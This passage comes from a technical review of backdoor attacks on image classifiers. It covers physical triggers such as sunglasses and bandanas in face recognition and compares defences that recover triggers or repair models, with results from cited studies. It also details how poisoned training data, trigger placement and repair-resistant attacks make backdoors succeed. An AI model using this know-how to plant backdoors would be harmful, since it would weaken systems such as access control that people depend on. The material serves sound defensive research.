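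A mask for one trigger is less help against another. A traffic-sign model with nine identical white squares as triggers took three rounds to repair. The first round disabled only one square, so the other two must have disabled several at once. Repairing some positions therefore helped at others, but a defender who stopped after one round would have left most of the squares active.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which repairs a model by training a small set of added weights, reports that retraining against a decoy label leaves the attack success rate unchanged, and that only retraining against the attacker's real label removes the backdoor. Retraining with the recovered triggers for all labels avoids the risk of choosing the wrong label.

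*LoRA as Oracle* also uses the shape of the recovered mask to choose a repair. If the mask is compact, the method treats the trigger as local and retrains the model with the mask. A large, diffuse mask suggests that the real trigger covers the whole image, so the method fine-tunes on clean images instead. This is a sensible way to avoid retraining with a meaningless mask, but the WaNet models show that a good enough search can return a compact mask even when the trigger covers the whole image.

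### Alternative triggers after a repair

If many inputs activate a backdoor, unlearning one might leave the others working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two model architectures and three sets of small photographs, with four kinds of trigger: a white square, a faint overlay, the WaNet warp and a trigger that changes with each image.

They first measured how the original trigger changes the model's internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label. They subtracted the average features of clean images from those of triggered images to get a "backdoor direction". For each test image, they then searched for a faint change that both produces the attacker's label and moves the features in this direction. They call these changes alternative triggers.

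On CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still worked after two recent repairs that had largely disabled the original triggers. BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8.58% and 21.13%, but the alternatives still succeeded on 74.22% to 87.48% of images. NAD, which trains the model to imitate a clean one, reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 7.86% and 10.43%, but the alternatives still succeeded on 63.38% to 85.02% of images. With ten labels, chance alone would produce a success rate of about 10%.

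Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning in a favourable case, where the defender has the attacker's actual trigger. They retrained the models for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, except for the trigger that changes with each image. Alternative triggers often remained highly effective, and a new search on the repaired models again found strong ones.

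Retraining with the alternative triggers didn't help much either. In a CIFAR-10 model with the white-square backdoor, these triggers still worked on 97.70% of images after the model had trained on correctly labeled images containing them.

These numbers are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they first appear. Each alternative trigger is tailored to one image, like an adversarial example, and models without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels succeeded on 98.18% of images in an unrepaired white-square model. On clean models, Abad and colleagues tested only the original triggers, which worked at about chance level. They did not search for alternative triggers on those models, so it isn't clear how much of the search's success after a repair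 depends on the backdoor.

Alignment with the backdoor direction doesn't prove that a synthetic mask uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that moving features along this direction strongly raises the model's score for the attacker's label. Any change that makes the model choose that label must also raise this score relative to the others, so it may well move the features in a similar direction even if it is unrelated to the backdoor. They report that the standard attack and their own had similar success rates and alignment, which they interpret as both methods reaching the same backdoor region.

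Sun and colleagues' patches are better evidence that one backdoor has many triggers, because each patch works on many images and the same procedure failed on clean models. But they attacked unrepaired models. A stronger test of unlearning would search both repaired and clean models for fixed alternative triggers that work across images. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a trigger to future work.

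They also conclude that alternative triggers make detection easier, since a defender can use any trigger that activates the backdoor, not just the attacker's. The Neural Cleanse results support this, as the method flagged the right label in Trojan Square using a mask with 9% of the true mask's norm, in a different part of the image. The defender still has to distinguish such a trigger from the natural backdoors and adversarial examples in clean models. Counting a model's mistakes isn't enough to make that distinction. When Abad and colleagues altered images to cause any error, the attacker's label was among the least common wrong answers, and in one WaNet model it accounted for only 1.03% of predictions.

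## What changes when the trigger is a real object in the scene?

The repairs described so far all dealt with digital triggers, where the attacker controls every altered pixel. With a physical trigger, the attacker loses that control but no longer has to edit the image before it reaches the model. Putting on a pair of sunglasses, for example, can activate the backdoor.

### Seven everyday objects

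For their study of physical backdoors, Wenger and colleagues used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. The objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings and two temporary tattoos, one filled in and one outlined. Of the 3,205 pictures, 2,670 show one of the objects. No public dataset showed the same object on many people, although a later project by Wenger and colleagues searches public photo collections for examples.

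Wenger and colleagues trained each model to identify the volunteer in a photograph. They started with three networks already trained to recognise faces (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) and retrained only the last layers. In each of the main experiments, photographs showing one trigger object made up 25% of the training data and carried the attacker's chosen label. They repeated the attack with each volunteer as that label, and the table gives the average success rate.

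| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

A model without a backdoor scores about 10% here, because the test photographs include the target person.

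Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, though white tape was weaker on DenseNet. With these six objects, clean accuracy stayed at 98% or higher on VGG16, but on the other two networks it fell to between 90% and 94% for several of them. Clean models reached 99% to 100%, so a customer with one for comparison might have noticed the drop. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, which is true only of VGG16.

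The backdoors also worked outside the original conditions. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test pictures generally disabled the backdoor only when it also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The bandana worked on 95% of faces from new videos filmed with a different phone in a different place. When the attacker could poison the photographs of only 10 people out of 75, the sunglasses, tattoos and bandana still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. In a small test outside face recognition, a smiley sticker on objects such as mugs and backpacks succeeded around 90% of the time.

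### Why earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues found that the earrings worked less well because of their position, not their size, since tattoos of about the same size worked. When they edited the photos to move the earrings to the middle of the face and trained new VGG16 models, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the other objects down to the neck, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

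A face recogniser has learned to tell people apart mainly by features near the centre of the face. In a model with an earring backdoor, heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions showed the same focus, even on pictures with the earrings. An object at the edge of the face has little effect on such a network, and retraining only the last layers leaves most of the network unchanged.

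Wenger and colleagues suggest that the model fits the poisoned labels by linking the attacker's label to incidental facial features in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that label to clean faces with similar features. On DenseNet, a bandana at the neck had an attack success rate of 95%, but clean accuracy was only 64%. The earring models tended to mistake clean faces for the target person. A model that gave every picture the attacker's label would have an attack success rate of 100%, so a high rate is poor evidence that a model has learned the trigger unless its clean accuracy is also high.

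This narrows the search for a defender who draws synthetic masks. On a face recogniser, a mask over the eyes or cheeks is more likely to resemble a working trigger than one at the edge of the picture.

### Other objects that activate the backdoor

Objects that resemble a real trigger object can also set off the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often.

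The sunglasses backdoor was much more specific. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in the clean training data, and their correctly labelled photographs had taught the model that glasses in general do not indicate the attacker's label. When the researchers removed these three people from the data and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

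Correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas had a similar effect on the bandana backdoor. Accidental activations became much rarer but did not disappear.

This resembles unlearning, but the extra photographs made the backdoor more specific without removing it, because the poisoned photographs were still in the training set and the model kept learning the original trigger from them. A defender's retraining set would not contain the poisoned photographs, so unlearning could remove more of the backdoor. But a model that has learned to ignore similar bandanas may still respond to the attacker's bandana.

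### Four defences against physical triggers

Wenger and colleagues tried four defences on models backdoored with the six effective objects. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small mask can make the model predict. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for poisoned training images by checking whether some images produce different activity inside the model from others with the same label. STRIP blends each incoming picture with clean ones. If the prediction hardly changes, the picture probably contains a trigger.

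The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of poisoned images that the other three identified.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
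| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse did best on the dots and missed every model with a tattoo or bandana backdoor. Large triggers are known to interfere with its test, which could explain the weaker results on bandanas and sunglasses, but not on tattoos, which are small. The trigger's position may also matter, because Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed mask and pattern that works on every clean picture, while the model learned an object that appeared in a slightly different place each time. The experiments did not separate the effects of size and position.

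Activation Clustering did no better than guessing. It wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images and caught a smaller share of the poisoned ones. STRIP missed most triggered images because a real object fades into the scene when another image is blended over it, whereas a bright digital pattern stays visible.

For Spectral Signatures, the researchers also deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model from scratch, but the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The filter probably left enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor again. If 25 of every 100 training images carry the trigger and the filter finds 44% of them, 14 poisoned images remain among 89, or about 16%. Physical backdoors in this study needed 15% to 25% poisoned data to work well. Any clean images the filter deleted by mistake would have raised the poisoned share further.

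### Do real objects look normal to the model?

Wenger and colleagues suggest that these failures share a cause. A model may already represent real objects among the features it uses for ordinary pictures, so a face with a trigger activates many of the same neurons as a clean face. They measured the correlation between the two sets of activations, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 in the last convolutional layer, which still processes the image by region, and from 0.33 to 0.74 in the last fully connected layer, which is close to the model's final answer.

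These figures fit the failure of Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, which both assume that poisoned images stand out inside the model. They are a weaker explanation for Neural Cleanse's results, because the dots had some of the highest correlations, 0.86 and 0.68, yet Neural Cleanse flagged them more often than any other trigger.

The comparison also lacks a digital trigger. It would help to know how a white square scores, because two pictures of faces should activate many of the same neurons whatever is stuck on them. According to the caption, all the figures come from a single model with a sunglasses backdoor, but the main text refers to several backdoored models. If the caption is right, only the sunglasses figures, 0.60 and 0.33, describe a trigger that the model had learned, and they are the lowest for each layer.

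### What the failures imply for mask-based repair

These experiments tested whether Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor, whether two filters can clean the training data, and whether STRIP detects triggered pictures. None of them retrained a model with a recovered mask, so it is an inference that mask-based repair fails against physical triggers. The inference rests on the standard procedure, which makes no repair for a label that the detection test doesn't flag.

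The inference holds for a defender who relies on the flagging step, but a defender could instead retrain with the triggers recovered for all ten labels. The success of this approach depends on whether the trigger recovered for the attacker's label activates the same neurons as the real object, which the study did not measure. The study also left out Fine-Pruning because it requires a set of trusted clean images, though unlearning with a mask requires one too.

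An experiment with facial expressions comes closer to testing the masks themselves. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained models to give the attacker's label to anyone who smiled, arched their eyebrows, narrowed their eyes or slightly opened their mouth. The photographs were real, and the backdoors worked on 60% to 90% of test pictures at the higher of two poisoning levels. Neural Cleanse identified the right label only for the arched eyebrows. The triggers it recovered worked on 0% of pictures for the smile, 50% for narrowed eyes, and 10% each for arched eyebrows and the slightly open mouth.

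Retraining with a mask that does not activate the backdoor would probably achieve little. But the test set had only ten triggered pictures per expression, so each picture changes the rate by ten percentage points. The low rates are also strange because a large enough mask can produce any label. They may reflect a search that stopped too early or used too few images, rather than anything special about smiles.

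Restricting the search to real objects may help. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to identify which wearable object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activates a compromised face recogniser. The correct object was among their method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. The method identifies the trigger but does not remove the backdoor.

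### From edited pictures to real objects

One result in the face study is more encouraging for synthetic masks. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean portraits. They trained backdoored models on these edited pictures and tested them on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones across a range of poisoning levels. The BadNets paper had already reported a similar example, in which a model trained with a digital yellow square misread a photographed stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

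The pasted sunglasses lacked the shadows and reflections of a real pair, but they still activated the backdoor. Photographic realism may therefore matter less than having the right object in the right place. If so, a defender could make useful retraining images with simple cut-outs.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion. The researchers planted a backdoor with edited pictures and activated it with real photographs, whereas a defender would have to weaken a backdoor learned from real photographs by retraining on edited pictures. They also pasted in a picture of the actual trigger, which a defender does not have.

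Small fixed patches carry over to photographs much less well. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) backdoored CIFAR-10 models with a 3×3-pixel square, always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. When they printed some triggered images and photographed the prints from different distances, the backdoor failed. It worked on the same prints if the training had included randomly flipped and shrunken copies of the poisoned images.

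This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Wenger and colleagues also trained on altered copies of every picture, flipped, rotated by up to 30° or shifted by up to a tenth of its width or height. Such alterations are commonly used to enlarge small datasets, but here they also taught the model to recognise the trigger in different positions. Li and colleagues found that repair with Neural Cleanse reduced the fixed square's success rate to below 1%, but they did not test it on the models that had learned to tolerate movement, which are the ones a real object could activate.

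### Traffic signs and other objects

Results are mixed for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on street scenes in which software had put a blue square on some of the traffic signs. They then tested the detectors on photographs of real signs with a physical version of the trigger.

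A standard attack that changes a sign's label, with the trigger in a fixed position, succeeded 93–97% of the time on digitally edited pictures and 80–94% of the time on photographs of physical triggers. Success rates fell further for attacks that make signs disappear from the detector's output. One existing method fell from 62% to 15% on one of the detectors, and the new method that Dunnett and colleagues propose fell from 93–98% to 60–85%. The photographs came from a different dataset with different signs and scenes, so the switch from digital to physical triggers does not account for all of the drop.

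A detector may give the same sign two labels, so the attack's success rate doesn't show how often the detector still finds the correct one. In one detector with the standard attack, the attacker's label appeared on 80% of the photographed signs, but the correct label appeared on 81%. On edited pictures, the correct label appeared on only 34%.

*Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that triggers with a fixed pattern became much less reliable as the camera's angle and distance changed. Training on varied, generated pictures of an object produced a backdoor that a real basketball could activate. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* tested detectors on real-world videos. Attack success rates were at or near 100% in most of the videos, despite movement, changing light and a flexible trigger. Some detectors were more resistant when the attacker could alter only the training data.

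### How far a backdoor generalises

Two recent studies measured more systematically what happens when the trigger at test time differs from the one in training. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a trigger, such as its size or opacity. They found that a model that learns a weak version of a trigger usually responds to stronger versions too, but a model that learns a strong version often ignores weaker ones.

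For example, a CIFAR-10 model that learned a solid square gave the attacker's label to 99.98% of images with that square. The rate fell to 46.49% when the square was at half opacity and to 10.25%, about chance level, at 30% opacity. A model that learned the square at 30% opacity gave the attacker's label to 98.72% of images with the square at that opacity and to all images with a solid square.

Enlarging a local patch can make it a weaker trigger. On a set of celebrity faces, a model that learned a patch 8 pixels wide responded to 99.79% of images with that patch, but to only 34.11% when the patch was 24 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to how little the small and large patches overlap in a high-resolution image.

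They also tested models trained on digital triggers with real stickers of different sizes, held at different distances, and with translucent pink plastic sheets in place of a faint overlay. A more distant object is a weaker trigger because it covers fewer pixels. The same asymmetry appeared, although success rates were generally lower than with digital triggers.

Unlearning might show a similar asymmetry. If a defender retrains only with large, solid masks, the model might learn to ignore those but still respond to a smaller or fainter trigger. Lin and colleagues varied the trigger when planting backdoors, so their results suggest this risk, but they did not test it.

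*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested variants that differ from the training trigger in more than strength. Most earlier backdoors worked well with their exact trigger but lost more of their effect on unseen variants than a backdoor designed to generalise. Variants worked better when they produced internal features similar to the original trigger's, and visual similarity alone was a poor guide. With the designed backdoor, the original trigger worked on 99.5% of images. Variants chosen because they produced similar internal features worked on 93.5%, random variants of the same general kind on 75.0%, and variants outside that range on 10.1%, again about chance.

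This fits the result with the pasted sunglasses, which look artificial to a person but evidently produce much the same features as a real pair. It also means that synthetic masks are better judged by how closely their effect on the model's internal features matches that of the attacker's object than by how real they look. That match is hard to check without a photograph of the object.

All the triggers in this study were digital, and the backdoor that generalised best was designed to generalise, so an ordinary physical backdoor may respond to fewer variants. Still, Feng and colleagues warn that recovering or suppressing one trigger may leave others working. Among the defences they tried, those that changed the model's internal features reduced the variants' success more than those that cleaned incoming images, but they often lowered clean accuracy more too.

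## What can a defender do when no single fixed mask describes the trigger?

A defender who expects several variants of a trigger can retrain the model against many of them, or repair the model without describing the trigger at all. Both approaches try to overcome a weakness in methods for recovering triggers. Abbasi and colleagues report that these methods work well against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image, but struggle when the trigger changes from image to image.

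Several newer methods are meant to handle "semantic" triggers, a term that some papers use for a real object in a photograph and others use for a digital effect, such as a colour filter, whose pixels depend on the image underneath. Removing a filter backdoor is only weak evidence that a method can remove one activated by real sunglasses.

### Retraining with a distribution of triggers

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) ran trigger inversion repeatedly on one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, each time from a different random start. The attacker's trigger was a single 3×3-pixel square, but the searches returned many different squares. These formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the attacker's, so a single search may return a trigger far from the original.

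Their solution is to train a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into triggers. Image generators normally learn from examples, but the defender has no examples of working triggers. The defender can only stamp a candidate on clean images and see how the model responds. The generator G therefore learns from these responses:

minimise over G: max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H

Here z is a set of random numbers, and G(z) is the trigger the generator makes from them. F is the probability the backdoored model assigns to the target label for images with this trigger. The threshold β sets how well a trigger has to work, H measures the variety of the generator's triggers, and α sets the weight given to variety.

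The first term disappears once a trigger reaches the threshold. With β = 0.8, a trigger that produces a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.2, while triggers at 0.85 and 0.99 have none. The first term therefore doesn't favor the strongest trigger over others that reach the threshold. The second term rewards the generator for spreading out over all of these triggers. If α is too small, the generator produces only a few triggers, and if α is too large, it produces many that don't work.

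H is the entropy of the triggers, which is hard to calculate directly. Because the generator always turns the same random numbers into the same trigger, H equals the mutual information between the numbers and the trigger, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A second network learns to estimate this mutual information.

The full method trains several generators with different thresholds. A low threshold covers a wide range of triggers, including weak ones, while a high threshold covers a narrower range of strong ones. Together, the generators approximate the whole trigger distribution in steps, so Qiao and colleagues call the algorithm a max-entropy staircase approximator, or MESA. To repair the model, the defender stamps generated triggers on about 1% of the retraining images, keeps the correct labels and trains for ten epochs.

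The main test used black-and-white 3×3 squares. Nine pixels can be coloured black or white in 512 ways, or 51 if patterns that differ only by a rotation, a flip or a swap of the two colours count as one. Each of the 51 patterns was used to backdoor a separate CIFAR-10 model, with attack success rates of 92.3% to 99.8%. Retraining with generated triggers cut these rates to between 1.2% and 5.9%, averaging 3.4%. Retraining with the attacker's own trigger gave an average of 2.4%. Retraining with a single recovered trigger gave attack success rates from 2.4% to 51.4%.

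These figures are for the best threshold, which a real defender could not identify without the attacker's trigger. But the choice of threshold mattered little, since the others also kept every model below 9.1%.

A checkerboard trigger shows why one recovered trigger may not be enough. The model learned to respond to the checkerboard, to the same pattern with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. A search for a single trigger can return only one of these.

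The experiment doesn't show that a defender needs a generator. Qiao and colleagues ran the single-trigger search ten times for each model but retrained with each result separately. Retraining with all ten at once would also have given the model a variety of triggers, and would have been simpler than using a generator.

MESA is also further from recovering a realistic mask than its results suggest. The defender has to know the trigger's approximate size, and the generator learns only a distribution of colour patterns for an opaque 3×3 block whose shape is fixed in advance. Qiao and colleagues propose adding a transparency value for each pixel so that the generator could learn the shape too, but they leave this to future work. They also used 8,000 clean images (about 800 per label) and tested only digital triggers.

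### Searching outside pixel space

A trigger that looks different in every image may be simple in another representation. For example, one kind of black-and-white filter changes the red, green and blue values by different amounts at each pixel. In hue, saturation and brightness values, the same filter only sets every saturation value to 0, which a fixed mask and pattern can describe exactly.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, build this idea into the stamping equation:

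x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

The function φ converts the image to another representation, where the mask and pattern are applied, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping equation. The defender doesn't know which representation suits the trigger, so UNICORN uses two neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹ and trains them together with the mask and pattern.

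Networks that can redraw an image can also destroy its content, so this much freedom could easily produce a meaningless answer. UNICORN therefore adds four constraints. Among them, an image converted to the new representation and back must come out nearly the same, the mask may cover only about 10% of that representation, and the stamped image must still look similar to the original.

The fourth constraint ties the search to the backdoor. UNICORN looks for a small part of the model's internal features that carries the trigger's effect. It combines the values of those features from a stamped image with the remaining feature values from a different clean image, then checks that the model still predicts the target label. In one set of tests, removing this constraint lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%.

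The defender needs only ten clean images per label. The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked in a CIFAR-10 model on new images.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Faint overlay | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Striped signal | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| "1977" photo filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| WaNet warp | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.83% | 99.33% |

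UNICORN's advantage is greatest for triggers that don't fit a mask over pixels. It also detected all 20 models with the photo-filter backdoor, while Neural Cleanse detected only two. Each method wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models, so UNICORN's extra flexibility did not cause more false alarms in this small test.

A recovered trigger can have a high success rate without resembling the attacker's. Wang, Mei and colleagues also compared the internal features that the two triggers produce, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the features point in the same direction. The score was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for the warp, 0.72 for the filter and 0.69 for reduced colour depth. Feature similarity is more useful than success rate for repair, since Feng and colleagues found that it predicts which trigger variants activate a backdoor.

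However, the UNICORN experiments test trigger recovery and backdoor detection but include no retraining. All eight attacks were digital edits. A physical trigger such as sunglasses would fit the equation if φ could move every face into the same position and lighting, but it isn't clear that the search could learn such a conversion from ten images per label.

*DISTIL* (2025) searches for the trigger inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained on large collections of pictures. It adjusts the generator's internal representation to produce a trigger. Because it needs no clean images, it would suit a defender who has only the suspect model, although unlearning would still require correctly labeled images.

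### Reconstructing the triggered images

Unlearning needs triggered images with correct labels, but they don't have to come from a mask. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) generates such images for triggers that alter almost the whole picture, such as filters and warps.

DECK uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet to turn each clean image into features. A transformation layer changes the features, and a decoder turns them back into an image. Gradient descent adjusts only the transformation layer until the suspect model misclassifies the resulting images. The defender then retrains the model on these images with their correct labels.

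The transformation layer does the job of the mask and pattern using a convolution, which replaces each feature value with a weighted sum of that value and its neighbours. With a weight of 1.2 on the value itself and 0 on the neighbours, 100 becomes 120 and 200 becomes 240. The weights are the same for every image, but the change depends on the existing values. A fixed mask and pattern can't do this because they always shift a given pixel towards the same colour.

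In tests on 50 models with six kinds of whole-image backdoor, DECK reduced the average attack success rate from 99.06% to 1.94%. The best of seven other repairs reduced it to 14.58%.

The method treats planted and natural backdoors alike. In a normally trained ImageNet model, DECK found a slight colour shift that made the model label 96% of the fish images as birds. The altered images had colours typical of the bird photographs, so the model had probably learned to rely on those colours. Retraining makes such shifts harder to find, whether or not an attacker caused them.

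*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* extended the approach in 2026 to both patches and triggers that vary with the image. Its method, MARTINI, still uses an encoder, a transformation layer and a decoder. It reconstructs images that reproduce the backdoor's effect, then retrains the model on them with their correct labels. Across 14 attacks, MARTINI reduced the average attack success rate from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 other repair methods reduced it to 26.56%.

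The 14 attacks cover most of the digital triggers in the literature:

- **Patches:** BadNets, a patch whose pattern and position change, and a small grid added to correctly labelled images.
- **Overlays and signals:** a blended random pattern, a version of it designed to evade defences, and faint stripes.
- **Warps and filters:** WaNet, Instagram-style filters, and a generated style such as the colours of a sunrise.
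- **Patterns made by a network or an optimiser:** the input-aware attack, LIRA, an attack that hides a short text in the image, Narcissus and COMBAT.

Plain fine-tuning repaired 17 of 34 street-sign models with filter backdoors. MOTH, which retrains with patch-like triggers for pairs of labels, repaired 28. MARTINI repaired all 34 and reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55%. Retraining with patch-like triggers therefore helped against filter backdoors, but MARTINI's reconstructed, filter-like triggers worked better.

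MARTINI also worked against an attacker who knew about it. While planting the backdoor, this attacker repeatedly retrained the model against the triggers that MARTINI recovered, so that the backdoor would survive repair. After repair, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time, close to chance for ten labels. The attack had also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 91.52% to 83.12%, which a customer might have noticed.

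None of these triggers was a real object in front of a camera. MARTINI's "semantic" triggers are digital edits that depend on the image's content. Sunglasses, by contrast, completely cover part of the face and leave the rest almost unchanged. MARTINI can handle patches, so it may be able to imitate such an object, but its tests don't include one.

### Repairing the model's features

A trigger affects the prediction only by changing the model's internal features, so a defender can work with that change directly, without finding the pixels that would cause it. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) applies the steps of Neural Cleanse in feature space. It searches for the feature change that makes the model predict each label, flags the label that needs an abnormally small change, and fine-tunes the model with that change.

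Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, don't search for a trigger in either space. Their method, presented in 2025, begins by calculating a prototype for each label, which is roughly the average features of its clean images. The difference between two prototypes gives a direction:

V = Pₜ − P꜀

Here P꜀ is the prototype of an image's correct label and Pₜ is the prototype of the attacker's label. The method assumes that a trigger pushes an image's features roughly along V. In the last convolutional layer of the researchers' test network, the direction of V closely matched that of the shift caused by real triggers.

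Fine-tuning then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L₀ + λ·cos(∇Lₚ, V)

L₀ is the classification loss, and Lₚ is the squared distance between an image's features and its prototype. The gradient of Lₚ with respect to the features points from the prototype towards the image. The cosine is therefore 1 if the image deviates from its prototype straight towards the attacker's label, 0 if at a right angle to that direction, and −1 if in the opposite direction.

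Suppose there are only two features, with the correct prototype at (0, 0) and the attacker's at (4, 0). An image at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71, and one at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0. The penalty is lower for the second image, even though both are much closer to the correct prototype. The training images contain no trigger, so the repair works only if discouraging clean images from moving toward the attacker's prototype also weakens the trigger's effect.

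The defender needs the model and a small clean set, typically about 5% of the training data. The method makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, size or colour. The basic version needs the attacker's label, which Amula and colleagues get from Neural Cleanse. They describe its label predictions as reliable even when the trigger it recovers is wrong. However, Neural Cleanse missed most of the real-object backdoors that Wenger and colleagues tested.

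#### Results on sunglasses, tattoos and face coverings

Amula and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, using ten people for each trigger. The sunglasses were the only physical trigger, because they were real and already in the photographs. The tattoo and the face coverings were Snapchat filters, with one design for the tattoo and several for the coverings.

The table compares the method with plain fine-tuning and with FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours weights whose performance changes little when they are disturbed.

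| Trigger and measure | Before repair | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | Prototype defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, attack success | 86.19% | 74.45% | 25.97% | 4.97% |
| Sunglasses, clean accuracy | 93.33% | 98.33% | 89.35% | 71.67% |
| Tattoo, attack success | 72.10% | 31.85% | 9.23% | 2.40% |
| Tattoo, clean accuracy | 78.40% | 92.31% | 92.30% | 86.53% |
| Face covering, attack success | 99.69% | 21.10% | 48.19% | 3.33% |
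| Face covering, clean accuracy | 69.23% | 73.07% | 75.90% | 63.46% |

Of these three repairs, the prototype defence gave the lowest attack success rate on every trigger. The sunglasses result matters most because fine-tuning on clean photographs barely affected that backdoor. But clean accuracy fell by almost 22 percentage points. The repaired model misidentified more than a quarter of ordinary faces, which would make it useless for controlling access to a building.

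Amula and colleagues score each repair by averaging the share of clean accuracy it keeps and the share of attack success it removes. For the sunglasses, the method keeps 77% of the accuracy and removes 94% of the attack success, for a score of 0.86. FT-SAM has a similar score of 0.83, but the model it repairs would still let through about a quarter of the attacks, while the model repaired by the method would often misidentify people who aren't attacking it.

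The results also don't include triggered accuracy. The full collection has only about 31 photographs per celebrity, so the test sets are probably small.

The method did better on most digital triggers. On CIFAR-10, it brought the attack success rate below 7% for all six attacks. It was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 labels, where the rate remained between 14% and 21%.

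If the attacker's target label is unknown, another version of the defense treats each label in turn as the target, so it doesn't rely on Neural Cleanse. This version cut the sunglasses trigger's success rate to 1.67%, but the model's clean accuracy fell further, to 63.33%.

### Pruning masks

Unlike a trigger mask, a pruning mask applies to parts of the network, usually the channels of a convolutional layer. Each channel responds to a particular kind of visual feature. A value of 1 keeps a channel and 0 switches it off for every image, so the mask contains no information about where a trigger appears.

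Choosing which channels to prune is difficult because a channel can serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) address this in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* by learning two opposite masks. The first should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary behaviour, while the second, called the inverse mask, should keep the backdoor and remove the ordinary behaviour.

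Each channel has two learned values, a and s, both between 0 and 1. If r is a steep curve that rounds its input towards 0 or 1, the two masks are:

pruning mask: r(a) + s·r(1 − a)

inverse mask: r(1 − a) + s·r(a)

When s is near 1, both masks keep the channel, so the two versions of the network share it. When s is near 0, only one mask keeps the channel, which stays in the clean version if a is near 1 and in the backdoored version if a is near 0. If the two versions didn't share most channels, the network would have to split into two complete halves.

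The defender has no triggered images to help find the backdoor channels, so the method makes substitutes. For each clean image, it searches for a change that alters the full model's prediction and has the same effect in the backdoored version. That version lacks channels that ordinary classification depends on, so the change must work largely through the remaining channels, including the backdoor. The method then adjusts the pruning mask until these changes no longer alter the clean version's predictions, and repeats the process.

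This repair works without a trigger mask, but it still uses synthetic triggers, and its success also depends on their quality. The attack success rate after repair was lower when more of the altered images received the attacker's label, which meant the search had come closer to the real backdoor.

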